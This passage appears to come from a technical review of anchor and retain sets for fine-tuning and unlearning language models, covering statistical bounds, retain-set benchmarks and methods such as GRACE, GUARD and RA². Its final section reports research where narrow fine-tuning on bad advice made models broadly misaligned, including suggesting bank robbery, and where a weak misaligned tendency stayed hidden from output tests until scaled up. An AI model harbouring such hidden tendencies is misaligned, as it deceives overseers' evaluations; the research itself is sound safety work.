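with probability 1 − δ, where s is a tolerance for the optimiser. With one limit, 1,000 examples, s = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.073. The number of weights in the model doesn't appear.

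However, the proof assumes either an optimiser that reliably gets close to the best possible weights or convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and it applies to a random mixture of models from different stages of training. Ordinary fine-tuning meets none of these conditions. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues therefore tested simpler versions that have no guarantee. These are the test results for one of them, averaged over 100 random splits. A negative violation means that the model met every limit with some margin.

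| Task | Worst violation, one dataset | Worst violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business matching | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income from census data | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Both approaches used the same total amount of data. Splitting it reduced the constraint violation but increased errors in three tasks, and made no real difference in business matching. For the income and reoffending tasks, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues chose networks larger than necessary so that overfitting would show.

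Xue and colleagues later tried the two-dataset method on the census data with a simple logistic regression. The limit held on test data only slightly more often, and the error rate varied more. In two further comparisons, the method also met the limit better than the plain method did, but its error rate was similar or worse. These results are compatible with the table. A simple model overfits little, so splitting the data leaves little overfitting to correct, and in simulations Cotter, Gupta and colleagues found the largest benefit with the largest networks. Splitting the data also adds no safety margin, so the search can still end at the limit, and the true value may be above or below it. The method might help more with language models, which can overfit badly, but none of these experiments used one.

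### The rule of three

To check a finished model, a developer needs much less theory. One can take n fresh off-target prompts that played no part in training, run both models on them, and count failures, such as a KL above 0.5. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. If 300 held-out prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 300 would raise that figure to about 1.6%. The size of the model doesn't matter, and neither does the way it was trained, because the calculation uses only the count.

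At a 1% failure rate, a service with a million daily messages still has 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure. The rule also doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

The calculation requires that the model was fixed before anyone drew the prompts, so it doesn't apply to anchors used in training. Training adjusts the weights until the model passes on those prompts, and a model that had memorised 300 anchors would have no failures on them however it behaved on other inputs. The prompts used to set the multipliers in the two-dataset method are also ruled out, though they violate the requirement less severely.

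Reusing a test set weakens the rule in the same way. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests all of them on the same 300 prompts. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing without a failure. If the versions fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and the developer would release that one. Goh and colleagues describe the same problem at companies that compare each new model with its predecessor on one test set. Each decision makes the deployed model more dependent on that set, and their safe solution is to draw a fresh sample for each comparison.

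### From the anchor distribution to use

So far the other inputs have come from the same distribution as the anchors. Let A(x) be the probability of input x in the anchor distribution, U(x) its probability in use, and D(x) the KL between the two models on x. The mean drift in use is

Σ U(x) × D(x) = Σ A(x) × ( U(x) / A(x) ) × D(x).

Nothing has changed except that each term now includes A(x)/A(x). Let C be the largest value of U(x)/A(x) over all inputs. Since D(x) is never negative, replacing every ratio by C can only make the sum larger, so

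mean drift in use ≤ C × mean drift on the anchor distribution.

The argument fails for changes in cross-entropy loss, which can be negative.

The following invented example compares an anchor distribution with the traffic of a chat service.

| Category | Share of anchors | Share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Programming | 39.9% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Medical questions | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
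| Translation | 0% | 15% | No bound |

If the mean KL on the anchors is 0.01 and all of the drift is in medical questions, which make up 0.1% of the anchors, the average KL on those questions is 0.01/0.001 = 10. They make up 5% of use, so they add 0.5 to the mean KL there, 50 times the anchor figure. Excluding translation, C is therefore at least 50, and it may be larger because some medical questions may be even more under-represented than the category as a whole. For translation, the ratio's denominator is zero because the anchors contain none, so the model could translate every sentence into gibberish without changing the anchor average.

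The factor also multiplies the sampling uncertainty. If the sample mean is 0.01 and the sampling margin is 0.003, the bound for use is 50 × (0.01 + 0.003) = 0.65.

If a category is present but rare, a developer who knows the categories' shares can give its anchors more weight. But 1,000 anchors from this distribution would contain about one medical question. Collecting 50 medical questions is better than giving that one a weight of 50, which would make a single prompt represent the entire category. Reweighting, including the method of Xue and colleagues, can't help with translation because it only shifts weight among examples already in the sample, and none of them are translation prompts.

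In practice, nobody can calculate C for a language model, because nobody knows the probability of every prompt. Comparing shares by category gives only a lower bound on C, and that bound depends on the choice of categories. A set can match the traffic topic by topic and still lack long conversations or prompts in Polish. In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, the harmful cases used the same test questions as the others and differed only in having a system prompt about coding. Traffic also changes after release, sometimes because users are looking for inputs that break the model.

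### From an average to single inputs

A low mean limits how common large changes can be. Because KL is never negative, Markov's inequality applies: a mean of 0.01 allows at most 1% of inputs to have a KL above 1, and at most 0.1% to have one above 10. For a service with a million messages a day, 0.1% is 1,000 messages, and the mean doesn't show which ones.

Chance constraints and limits on each anchor narrow this gap for the anchors themselves. In the extreme case, training must leave the output on every anchor unchanged. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much this protects other inputs.

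In a model with three weights whose output is the inner product of the weights and the input, an update Δ to the weights changes the output on input x by Δ · x. If this change must be zero for every anchor, the permitted updates are those at right angles to all the anchors, which form the null space of the anchor set. Null-space projection removes the part of the proposed training update that lies outside this space. Gradient Episodic Memory, by contrast, removes only the part that would raise a stored example's loss.

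Let the anchors be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and suppose training would like to make the update (1, −3, 2). Its inner products with the anchors are 1 and −3, so the projection subtracts 1 × (1, 0, 0) and −3 × (0, 1, 0), which leaves

Δ = (0, 0, 2).

This update doesn't change the output on either anchor, but it changes the output on the input (0.6, 0, 0.8) by 0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

| Input | Cosine similarity to nearest anchor | Change in output |
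|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0, 0.14) | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The input in the first row is much less similar to either anchor than the input in the second row, but it is fully protected because it is a combination of the two anchors. The change depends only on the part of an input that no combination of anchors can reproduce. Adding more anchors of the form (a, b, 0) would therefore protect nothing new. Adding (0, 0, 1) would protect every input, but the only allowed update would then be zero, so the model could not learn anything.

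### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network's output is not a simple product of weights and input, but a small weight update changes the output by approximately the dot product of the update and the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Gradient Episodic Memory relies on the same kind of approximation. A small update orthogonal to the gradients of all the anchors therefore leaves the outputs on them almost unchanged.

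Many updates can usually meet the constraint on the set and still change the model's behavior on other inputs. If each of 3,800 anchors contributes one condition, such as a fixed loss, a model with 7 billion weights keeps at least 6,999,996,200 free directions. The loss on an input outside the set stays the same only if its gradient is orthogonal to the training update. The usual objectives limit only an average, so they impose far fewer conditions than fixing every probability at every position of every answer would.

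Unlike the linear example, this version isn't exact, because gradients change as the weights move. An update that was harmless to an anchor at the start of training may harm it a thousand steps later, so the projection must be recomputed during training.

Applying the projection layer by layer avoids this. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights. If multiplying a layer's update by the input vectors from the anchors gives zero, the layer's output on the anchors stays the same, however large the update. If this is true of every layer, the whole network's output on the anchors also stays the same.

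But with 3,800 anchors of 100 words each, a layer receives 380,000 of those vectors. If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, they will probably span every available direction, which leaves no possible update. A practical method has to protect only the main directions, so it gives up the exact guarantee even for the anchors.

Smoothness can provide some protection for unsampled inputs. Suppose the change in output can't vary by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs. Then the output for an input at distance d from an unchanged anchor changes by at most L × d. In the linear example, L is 2, the length of the update. The input (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.89 away from the first anchor, so the limit is 1.79, and the actual change was 1.6. Nobody has a useful value of L for a language model. It could be very large, because a single word such as "not" can and should reverse an answer. The right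 measure of distance is also unclear, since two prompts can look alike to a reader and produce very different internal vectors.

If the model handles an unlisted request with the same internal features that it uses for some of the anchors, holding those features steady protects both, as with (0.7, 0.7, 0) in the table. Some inputs need no anchors. Plain gradient descent on the task moves a linear model only along combinations of the task inputs, so the model's output stays the same on any input at right angles to all of them. This may partly explain why narrow fine-tuning leaves so much of a model's behaviour unchanged. However, training also changes the model's behaviour on off-target inputs that share features with the target inputs, and an anchor set prevents this only where its own examples use those features.

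## How are retain sets built for unlearning?

The most direct tests of how to choose an anchor set come from unlearning.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) say in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* that using all training data outside the forget set as the retain set is impractical, because it could include nearly all the pre-training data. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) add in *GRACE* that records of the training data may be missing or incomplete. Requests to forget also tend to come from people who can identify an unwanted output but not the training examples behind it, so the developer can't draw an exact line between the forget set and the retain set.

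Even with full access, a developer would have to choose which data to put in the retain set. The unlearning runs in *GRACE* last 200 steps with batches of 8, which allows about 1,600 draws from that set.

### What goes in instead

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta use the example of a model that has to forget Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist and historian born in Florence. The forget set would contain questions such as "Where was Benedetto Varchi born?" and "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", and the retain set could draw on any of these sources.

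| Kind of data | What it holds | Example for Varchi |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Passages chosen without regard to the person, often from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | A paragraph about a hurricane |
| General-knowledge questions | Quiz questions, or questions about popular figures | "What is the capital of Australia?" |
| Direct neighbours | Things linked to the person, such as a birthplace, relatives or a school | "In which country is Florence?" |
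| Indirect neighbours | People of the same period, field or outlook, without a direct link | "What did Petrarch write?" |
| Syntactic neighbours | Questions with the same sentence form | "When was Donald Trump born?" |

General text is the easiest retain data to prepare because nobody has to write questions. For general-knowledge questions, developers can use an existing quiz collection. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses TriviaQA. But *Opt-Out* (2024) argues that a general retain set may fail to separate what a model knows about a person from related knowledge. For example, a model could lose the fact that Florence is in Italy even if it keeps its answer about Australia.

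The categories overlap. "When was Petrarch born?" is both an indirect and a syntactic neighbour. Some neighbour questions also call for information in the forget set. A full answer to "Which historians were born in Florence?" would include Varchi, so a developer should leave that question out of the retain set.

To find direct neighbours, developers usually follow links between Wikipedia pages. *Opt-Out* has a strict rule. It takes ten neighbours for each forgotten person, and each must be a person whose page links to the target's page and receives a link back. They must also rank in the top ten by page views over the past three years. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta object to requiring links in both directions. Varchi's page links to Florence, but Florence's page doesn't link to Varchi, so the rule would leave out a place that unlearning could easily affect. (*Opt-Out* would leave it out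 anyway, since Florence isn't a person.)

Indirect neighbours are harder to identify because the relevant connections are inside the model. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta use a shared profession as a proxy for these connections. Search-engine suggestions were patchy for little-known people, so they asked a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, for six names from the same field as each person to be forgotten.

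### What three benchmarks contain

The choice of benchmark often settles the matter, since many researchers use the retain data that comes with it.

| Benchmark | Who the model must forget | Neighbours | General material |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Indirect: the other invented authors | Test questions on real authors and world facts |
| WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning) | 100 people with little-read Wikipedia pages | Direct: pages linked from the person's page | Pages about popular people |
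| RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) | 200 famous people | Direct | Tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness |

None of the three has both direct and indirect neighbours. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, 20 per author. In its three standard versions, the model forgets 40, 200 or 400 questions and retains the other 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600. Bae and colleagues' figure of 3,800 is the size of the retain set in the middle version. Because the authors are invented, they have no real birthplace page or family tree, so TOFU can't measure whether forgetting a person damages what the model knows about their city.

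RWKU has the opposite problem because its people are so famous that facts about them probably appear throughout the training data, which makes those facts hard to remove. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta chose WPU because they expect real unlearning requests to come from people with a moderate online presence.

### Which neighbours matter most?

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta credit the syntactic set to Chang and Lee's *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025). They report that Chang and Lee found unlearning does the most damage to questions with the same sentence form as those in the forget set, and proposed a neighbour set of such questions to prevent that damage.

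A plausible reason is that a model can get worse at answering "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" in two ways. It can lose the link between Varchi and his birth date, or it can stop answering "When was … born?" questions with a date. Both raise the loss on the forget set. If the retain set contains no questions of that form, nothing in the objective discourages the second change.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta couldn't test this separately because WPU came with its own neighbour questions. They wrote their indirect-neighbour questions in a similar form to the forget questions, and the two sets were on average 40% similar by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Their results therefore mix the effects of topic and form.

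The experiment's forget set has 98 questions about 20 of WPU's people. The retain set has 1,801 questions: 364 on direct neighbours, 1,144 on indirect neighbours and 293 on general knowledge. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on both sets and the test questions, so that it had seen every answer. They then applied gradient difference, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

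The forgetting and utility scores range from 0 to 1 and combine word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning and the probability of the correct answer. The forgetting score is high when the model does badly on the forget set, and the utility score is high when it does well on 738 test questions about direct neighbours, indirect neighbours and general knowledge. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 for forgetting and 0.73 for utility. Each cell below gives forgetting first and utility second.

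| Retain set | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and general | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Indirect and general | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Balanced | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| All 1,801 questions | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta recommend a diverse mix of neighbours. But their results for the balanced set, which has equal numbers of direct and indirect neighbours for each person, don't support that advice. The balanced set had lower utility than the indirect set with two of the three methods. With DPO, its utility was 0.02 higher, but its forgetting score was 0.14 lower. They acknowledge that balancing didn't improve the scores.

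The last row comes from a separate test of sampling and supports them better. With all three methods, using everything gave at least as much utility as the indirect set and about the same or more forgetting.

However, the full set is also the largest, and a larger set means more training per pass. Each pass goes through the whole retain set once and repeats the 98 forget questions to match its length. Each forget question appears about 7 times per pass with the direct set, 15 times with the indirect set and 18 times with the full set. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of neighbour from the effect of the amount of training, and it gives no error margins.

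*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the forget questions fixed and changing the retain data. Its method needs only the name of the person to forget. It queries the model about the person ten times, keeps the names that appear in at least two replies, and then queries the model about those names to build a graph of what it associates with the person. The method writes neighbour questions by following paths through the graph that avoid the forgotten person. When that person is Taylor Swift, the answer to one such question is Ed Sheeran.

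They tried this on eight of RWKU's famous people, then replaced the neighbour questions with Wikipedia text. They tested the model on RWKU's own neighbour questions, on which it scored 0.6895 before unlearning.

| Retain term | Neighbour score with neighbour questions | Neighbour score with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5835 | 0.5644 |
| KL | 0.6157 | 0.6030 |

In both cases, the neighbour questions prevented about 15% of the loss that occurred with Wikipedia text, so most of the damage to the neighbours remained. Using these questions also made forgetting very slightly worse.

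Model-written questions can contain false statements. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct questions in the forget set from 0% to 100% and saw little difference. They did not run the same test on the neighbour set. Errors could matter more there, because a cross-entropy term would train the model to repeat them.

### How much of the set does training use?

Developers often draw only as many retain examples as forget examples in each pass through the data, so training may never use much of the retain set. The standard TOFU run makes five passes. With 40 forget questions, it uses at most 200 of the 3,960 retain questions, or 5%. With 400 forget questions, it could use 2,000 of 3,600, but drawing at random in each pass would repeat some questions across passes, so the run would use only about 1,600 different ones.

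Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta compared this one-to-one sampling with two alternatives. Cyclic sampling uses all 1,801 retain questions, repeating the forget questions to pair with them. Their own method, Modular Entity-Level Unlearning (MELU), also does this but pairs questions by person, so a question about Varchi goes with one about Florence rather than one about another person's birthplace. General questions get a random partner. Each cell again lists forgetting first, then utility.

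| Sampling | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, the same 98 each pass | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.71 |
| One-to-one, a new draw each pass | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| Matched by person (MELU) | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

The paper calls one-to-one sampling ineffective, but its comparison gave that method far less training on the forget questions. Every run made four passes, so the model trained on 392 forget questions, counting repeats, with one-to-one sampling and 7,204 with cyclic sampling. As a result, the one-to-one runs barely started to forget.

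In a check that supports this, they ran DPO for 100 passes with a new one-to-one draw of retain questions each time. It scored 0.79 for forgetting and 0.78 for utility, forgetting more than cyclic sampling did. Over 100 passes, random draws of 98 would miss only about 7 of the 1,801 retain questions, so one-to-one sampling can work if training lasts long enough to cover the set.

Matching by person clearly helped with DPO but made little difference with NPO. With gradient difference, it improved utility but reduced forgetting. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta suggest that related pairs give steadier gradients, though they do not establish the cause.

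### Choosing examples by gradient

Neighbour sets require data with some structure, such as names and links. *GRACE* describes a method that works from an unsorted pool of training data and a few examples of unwanted output. The method compares the directions in which examples push the model's weights, as did the gradient-based selection that Aljundi and colleagues tried on handwritten digits.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on every example. Shorten it by taking its inner products with a fixed collection of random lists of +1s and −1s. The short versions roughly preserve which gradients point the same way, and they avoid comparing billions of entries.
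2. Average the gradients of the unwanted outputs. Call the result f, the forget direction.
3. Set aside the examples whose gradients are most similar to f, four times as many as the forget set needs, and pick the forget set from among them.
4. From the gradient of every other example, remove the part that lies along f and keep the remainder.
5. Group these remainders into clusters, so that a common type of data can't crowd out the rest.
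6. From each cluster, pick ten examples whose remainders can be combined to approximate the cluster's average.

Step 4 uses the projection formula from Gradient Episodic Memory, but only to choose examples. It places no condition on the training steps.

Step 6 uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which avoids choosing near-duplicates. Suppose a cluster has three remainders, (1, 0), (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), and there is room for two. The average of all three is (0.67, 0.30). Ranking by similarity to the average would select (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), which are almost the same. Matching pursuit also selects (1, 0) first, but then subtracts its contribution to the average, 0.67 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.30). The best match to that is (0, 1), and a weighted sum of the two selected remainders reproduces the average exactly.

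Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues tested GRACE on two mixtures. One contained 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions, and the other contained 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. They compared GRACE with two simpler selectors that fill the retain set with the examples least similar to the forget set, in meaning or in gradient. Across four unlearning methods and two models, GRACE gave the highest utility in six of the eight method-model combinations. Its average utility was 0.39, compared with 0.35 and 0.31 for the other selectors, while forgetting was almost identical. The spread between runs was often larger than these differences.

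Part of the gain came from the forget set. Replacing GRACE's forget set with the one from the competing gradient-based method, while keeping GRACE's retain set, lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.55 on the biosecurity mixture and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter.

Neither alternative is a natural baseline for a retain set, because examples chosen to be as unlike the forget set as possible represent everything else poorly. The comparison also doesn't include a plain random sample, so it is unclear how much the clustering and matching improve on random choice.

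GRACE also leaves out the examples that neighbour sets are meant to include. In the Harry Potter mixture, step 3 sets aside 400 examples, at most 100 of which are Harry Potter passages. The other 300 or more are the harmless examples most similar to the forget set, and they can't enter the retain set. This wide margin is useful because the selector finds fewer than half of the Harry Potter passages, and the margin keeps some of the missed ones out of the retain set. But nothing then protects the harmless examples in the margin. The utility test uses 200 other examples and doesn't separately score those closest to the forget set, so it could easily miss damage there.

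### Weighting the forget set instead

A developer can also leave the retain set alone and use it to decide how strongly to unlearn each forget example. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, start from the fact that gradient ascent on a forget example moves the weights along its gradient. If gᵢ is that gradient and r is the average gradient over the retain set, a small step raises the average retain loss in proportion to

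aᵢ = r · gᵢ.

A high aᵢ means that forgetting example i damages the retain set. With n forget examples, GUARD gives each the weight

wᵢ = n × exp(−aᵢ/τ) / ( exp(−a₁/τ) + … + exp(−aₙ/τ) ).

The weights average 1, and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. Take three forget examples with scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Score aᵢ | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
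| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the average of weight times score is 1. At τ = 1 it is (0 + 0.73 + 0.54)/3 = 0.42, so the first step does less than half the damage to the retain set. But the model also unlearns the third example at about a quarter of the usual strength. If that example is somebody's home address, low average damage to the retain set does little to justify unlearning it so weakly.

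GUARD computes the weights once, before unlearning, and keeps them for all five passes, although the gradients change as the model does. Its scores also rely on an average over the retain set, so a forget example that badly harms one group of retain examples but helps another can have a score near zero.

On TOFU's largest forget set, GUARD raised the retain-set word-overlap score of plain gradient ascent from 0.18 to 22.40. The 124-fold increase that Niu and colleagues report mostly reflects how completely gradient ascent had destroyed the model. NPO is a better test of GUARD because it works reasonably well alone. The figures below measure how much NPO reduces retained performance, so lower is better.

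| Method | By word overlap | By probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 31.69 | 10.97 |
| NPO with GUARD, scores from 20% of the retain set | 17.78 | 5.69 |
| NPO with GUARD, scores from the full retain set | 14.32 | 2.87 |

A fifth of the retain set gave 80% of the improvement by the first measure and 65% by the second. This is plausible because GUARD needs only an average gradient, which can be estimated fairly well from 720 of TOFU's 3,600 questions.

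### Volume and coverage

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, went much further and cut a retain set to a twentieth of its size. Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction, works on a model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token at every layer and feed into the later layers. RMU, an established unlearning method, moves the vectors of forget-set text towards a random target. The moved vectors can be unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the later layers may then produce nonsense.

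RA² uses retain text to choose where to move the forget text's internal vectors. It runs the retain text through the model and stores 5,000 spread-out vectors from one layer. Ling and colleagues call these vectors "anchors", although an anchor set usually consists of examples. For each token of forget text, RA² finds the nearest stored vectors (three in the main set-up) and trains the model to move the token's vector towards their weighted average. A second loss term uses the retain text as an anchor set in the usual sense, keeping its vectors, one layer higher, close to those of the reference model.

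Ling and colleagues used text about hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set. They tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on harmless MMLU questions placed directly after a hazardous question. The accuracies are averages for Zephyr-7B over ten runs, and guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
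|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

With WikiText as the retain set, RMU and RA² both kept MMLU scores within two points of the original model's. But RMU's score fell almost to chance when a hazardous question came first, and RA² recovered only about half of that loss. In another test, an RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, but wrote gibberish when a note about a biosecurity review preceded the same question.

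For the volume experiment, Ling and colleagues used 500 WikiText examples, then progressively smaller subsets. They kept the total number of showings the same, so with 25 examples the model saw each one 20 times as often as with all 500. The last column covers harmless questions with an added label such as "biosecurity risk".

| Retain examples | MMLU | After a hazardous question | With a hazardous-sounding label |
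|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% | 56.3% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 48.4% |

The MMLU score was almost the same with 25 examples as with 500. It dipped at 250, but size alone can't explain the dip, since the score was higher with 100. The dip may reflect which passages happened to be in the 250-example subset.

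The scores near the forget set moved in both directions. The rise from 42% to 52% may reflect less forgetting with the smaller retain sets rather than better protection, but these results don't include how much the model forgot. When Ling and colleagues weakened the forgetting term by a third in a separate experiment, the same score rose from 45% to 54%, and accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 31% to 50%. The fall in the last column, from 56.3% to 48.4%, may be mostly noise. The scores in that column are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 questions, so the fall would be a difference of five questions.

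Adding examples from the same source increases a retain set's volume but does little for its coverage. All 500 passages come from one encyclopedia, so the last 475 mainly add more of what the first 25 already contain. Even 25 passages supply thousands of vectors, one for each token, which may be enough to preserve the model's behavior on ordinary prose. Adding more WikiText is like adding anchors of the form (a, b, 0) in the three-weight model described earlier. It does little to preserve the model's response to a harmless question that follows a hazardous one, because an encyclopedia has few passages like that.

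Ling and colleagues also changed the coverage inside the model without changing the text. They reduced the stored vectors from 5,000 to 512, which left fewer possible destinations for each forgotten token. MMLU stayed at about 57% and forgetting barely changed, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 41.8% to 37.0%.

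## How are anchor sets built to keep narrow training from changing a model's values?

In unlearning, a developer can look for neighbours of the forget set by following links, topics or sentence forms. This doesn't work for emergent misalignment, because the harmful answers appear on questions unrelated to the subject of the training data. Insecure code is also only one possible cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same domains did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

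Researchers can't observe a model's values directly, so they ask it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have a second language model score the answers. The misalignment rates below are the shares of answers that the second model scored as harmful.

### Matching examples from other domains

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to make a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise unchanged, to learn why fine-tuning doesn't produce such a model by itself. After plain fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of held-out medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

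They first tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice from other domains. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With smaller shares, it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one effectively. Misaligned answers to the general questions fell to 0% only when the bad advice was diluted one to twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They also cite Wang and colleagues' finding that when good and bad advice come from the same domain, a quarter of bad examples is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

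They then built an anchor set by having GPT-4o rewrite the medical data in another domain, such as finance. GPT-4o received each medical question with its correct and incorrect answers, and wrote an example with as similar a structure as possible. In an invented example, the medical question is "Can I drive after taking a sleeping pill?", with the correct answer "No, wait until tomorrow" and the incorrect answer "Yes, if you feel awake". The finance version is "Can I put my emergency savings into one company's shares?", with the answers "No, spread the risk" and "Yes, if you know the company".

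Training minimised the cross-entropy on the bad medical answers plus a weighted KL divergence from the original chat model on the parallel examples. The KL term covered both good and bad answers. The bad answers in this term do no harm, because it trains the model to match the original model's probabilities rather than to write those answers.

Two simple policies fit the medical data: give bad advice on medical questions, or give bad advice on everything. They agree on every medical question and disagree on the finance parallels. Suppose the original model starts its answer to the savings question with "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time. Under the narrow policy these figures stay the same and the KL is zero. If the broad policy changes them to 40% and 60%, the KL is

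0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) = 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70.

So the penalty applies only to the broad policy. Because the parallels have the same structure as the medical examples, the model also can't easily avoid the penalty by giving bad advice on every question of a certain length or form.

With this penalty, a model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The method worked with a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the internal vectors of a middle layer, and with LoRA adapters of two sizes, which are small trainable additions to that layer's weight matrices. The penalty had to be strong, and for the steering vector, a weight of one million gave the best narrow model.

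The anchors contained only advice, but they also protected the model's answers to general questions. This may be because broad misalignment is largely a single change that affects many inputs, so anchors in a few domains could block it in others too.

It is less clear why the KL penalty worked when interleaving failed. Giving interleaved anchors more weight dilutes the medical examples, but raising the weight on a KL penalty does not. The penalty also used both good and bad answers, and it compared full probability distributions. Any of these differences could explain the result.

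### Two warnings about the narrow model

A weaker penalty can produce a misleading 0%. With lower weights on the KL term, some fine-tuned models also seemed to have no misalignment on the general questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made:

weights = original weights + s × (learned change).

Setting s = 1 gives the model as trained. Emergent misalignment appeared at higher values. The models had learned the general tendency, but the penalty had kept it just too weak to show in their answers.

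An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully about once in 8,000 times. The log-odds of a harmful answer, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, are then about −9, where 0 means even odds. Suppose also that fine-tuning adds 3 to the log-odds and that this effect grows in proportion to s, which is only roughly true of a real network.

| Scale s | Log-odds of a harmful answer | Probability |
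|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −9 | 0.01% |
| 1 (as trained) | −6 | 0.25% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

At s = 1, someone who samples 100 answers has a 78% chance of seeing no harmful one. The KL between the original and the fine-tuned model is 0.002, well under 0.01, a level few users would notice. Yet fine-tuning has already moved the model a third of the way to even odds of a harmful answer. The test and the penalty both measure outputs, which hardly change until the tendency is strong.

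With a strong enough penalty, scaling up the learned change no longer brought out the misalignment, so those models did not retain a weak general tendency that scaling could amplify. A developer using anchors could run the same check by scaling up the learned change and repeating the evaluation.

The other warning is that anchors don't make a model resist the side effect in later training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues took models that had learned only the narrow behaviour, removed the KL term and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the adapters went back to general misalignment. Conversely, adding the KL term to a broadly misaligned model's training eventually makes the misalignment narrow. Anyone who trains an anchored model further on similar data therefore has to include the anchors in that training too.

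### Why training prefers the broad solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing how well the narrow and broad solutions fit the medical training data. They multiplied each solution's learned weight change by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each. The narrow solution typically needed a larger weight change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the broad solution's.

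They also tested stability by adding noise. If x is the learned change and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y.

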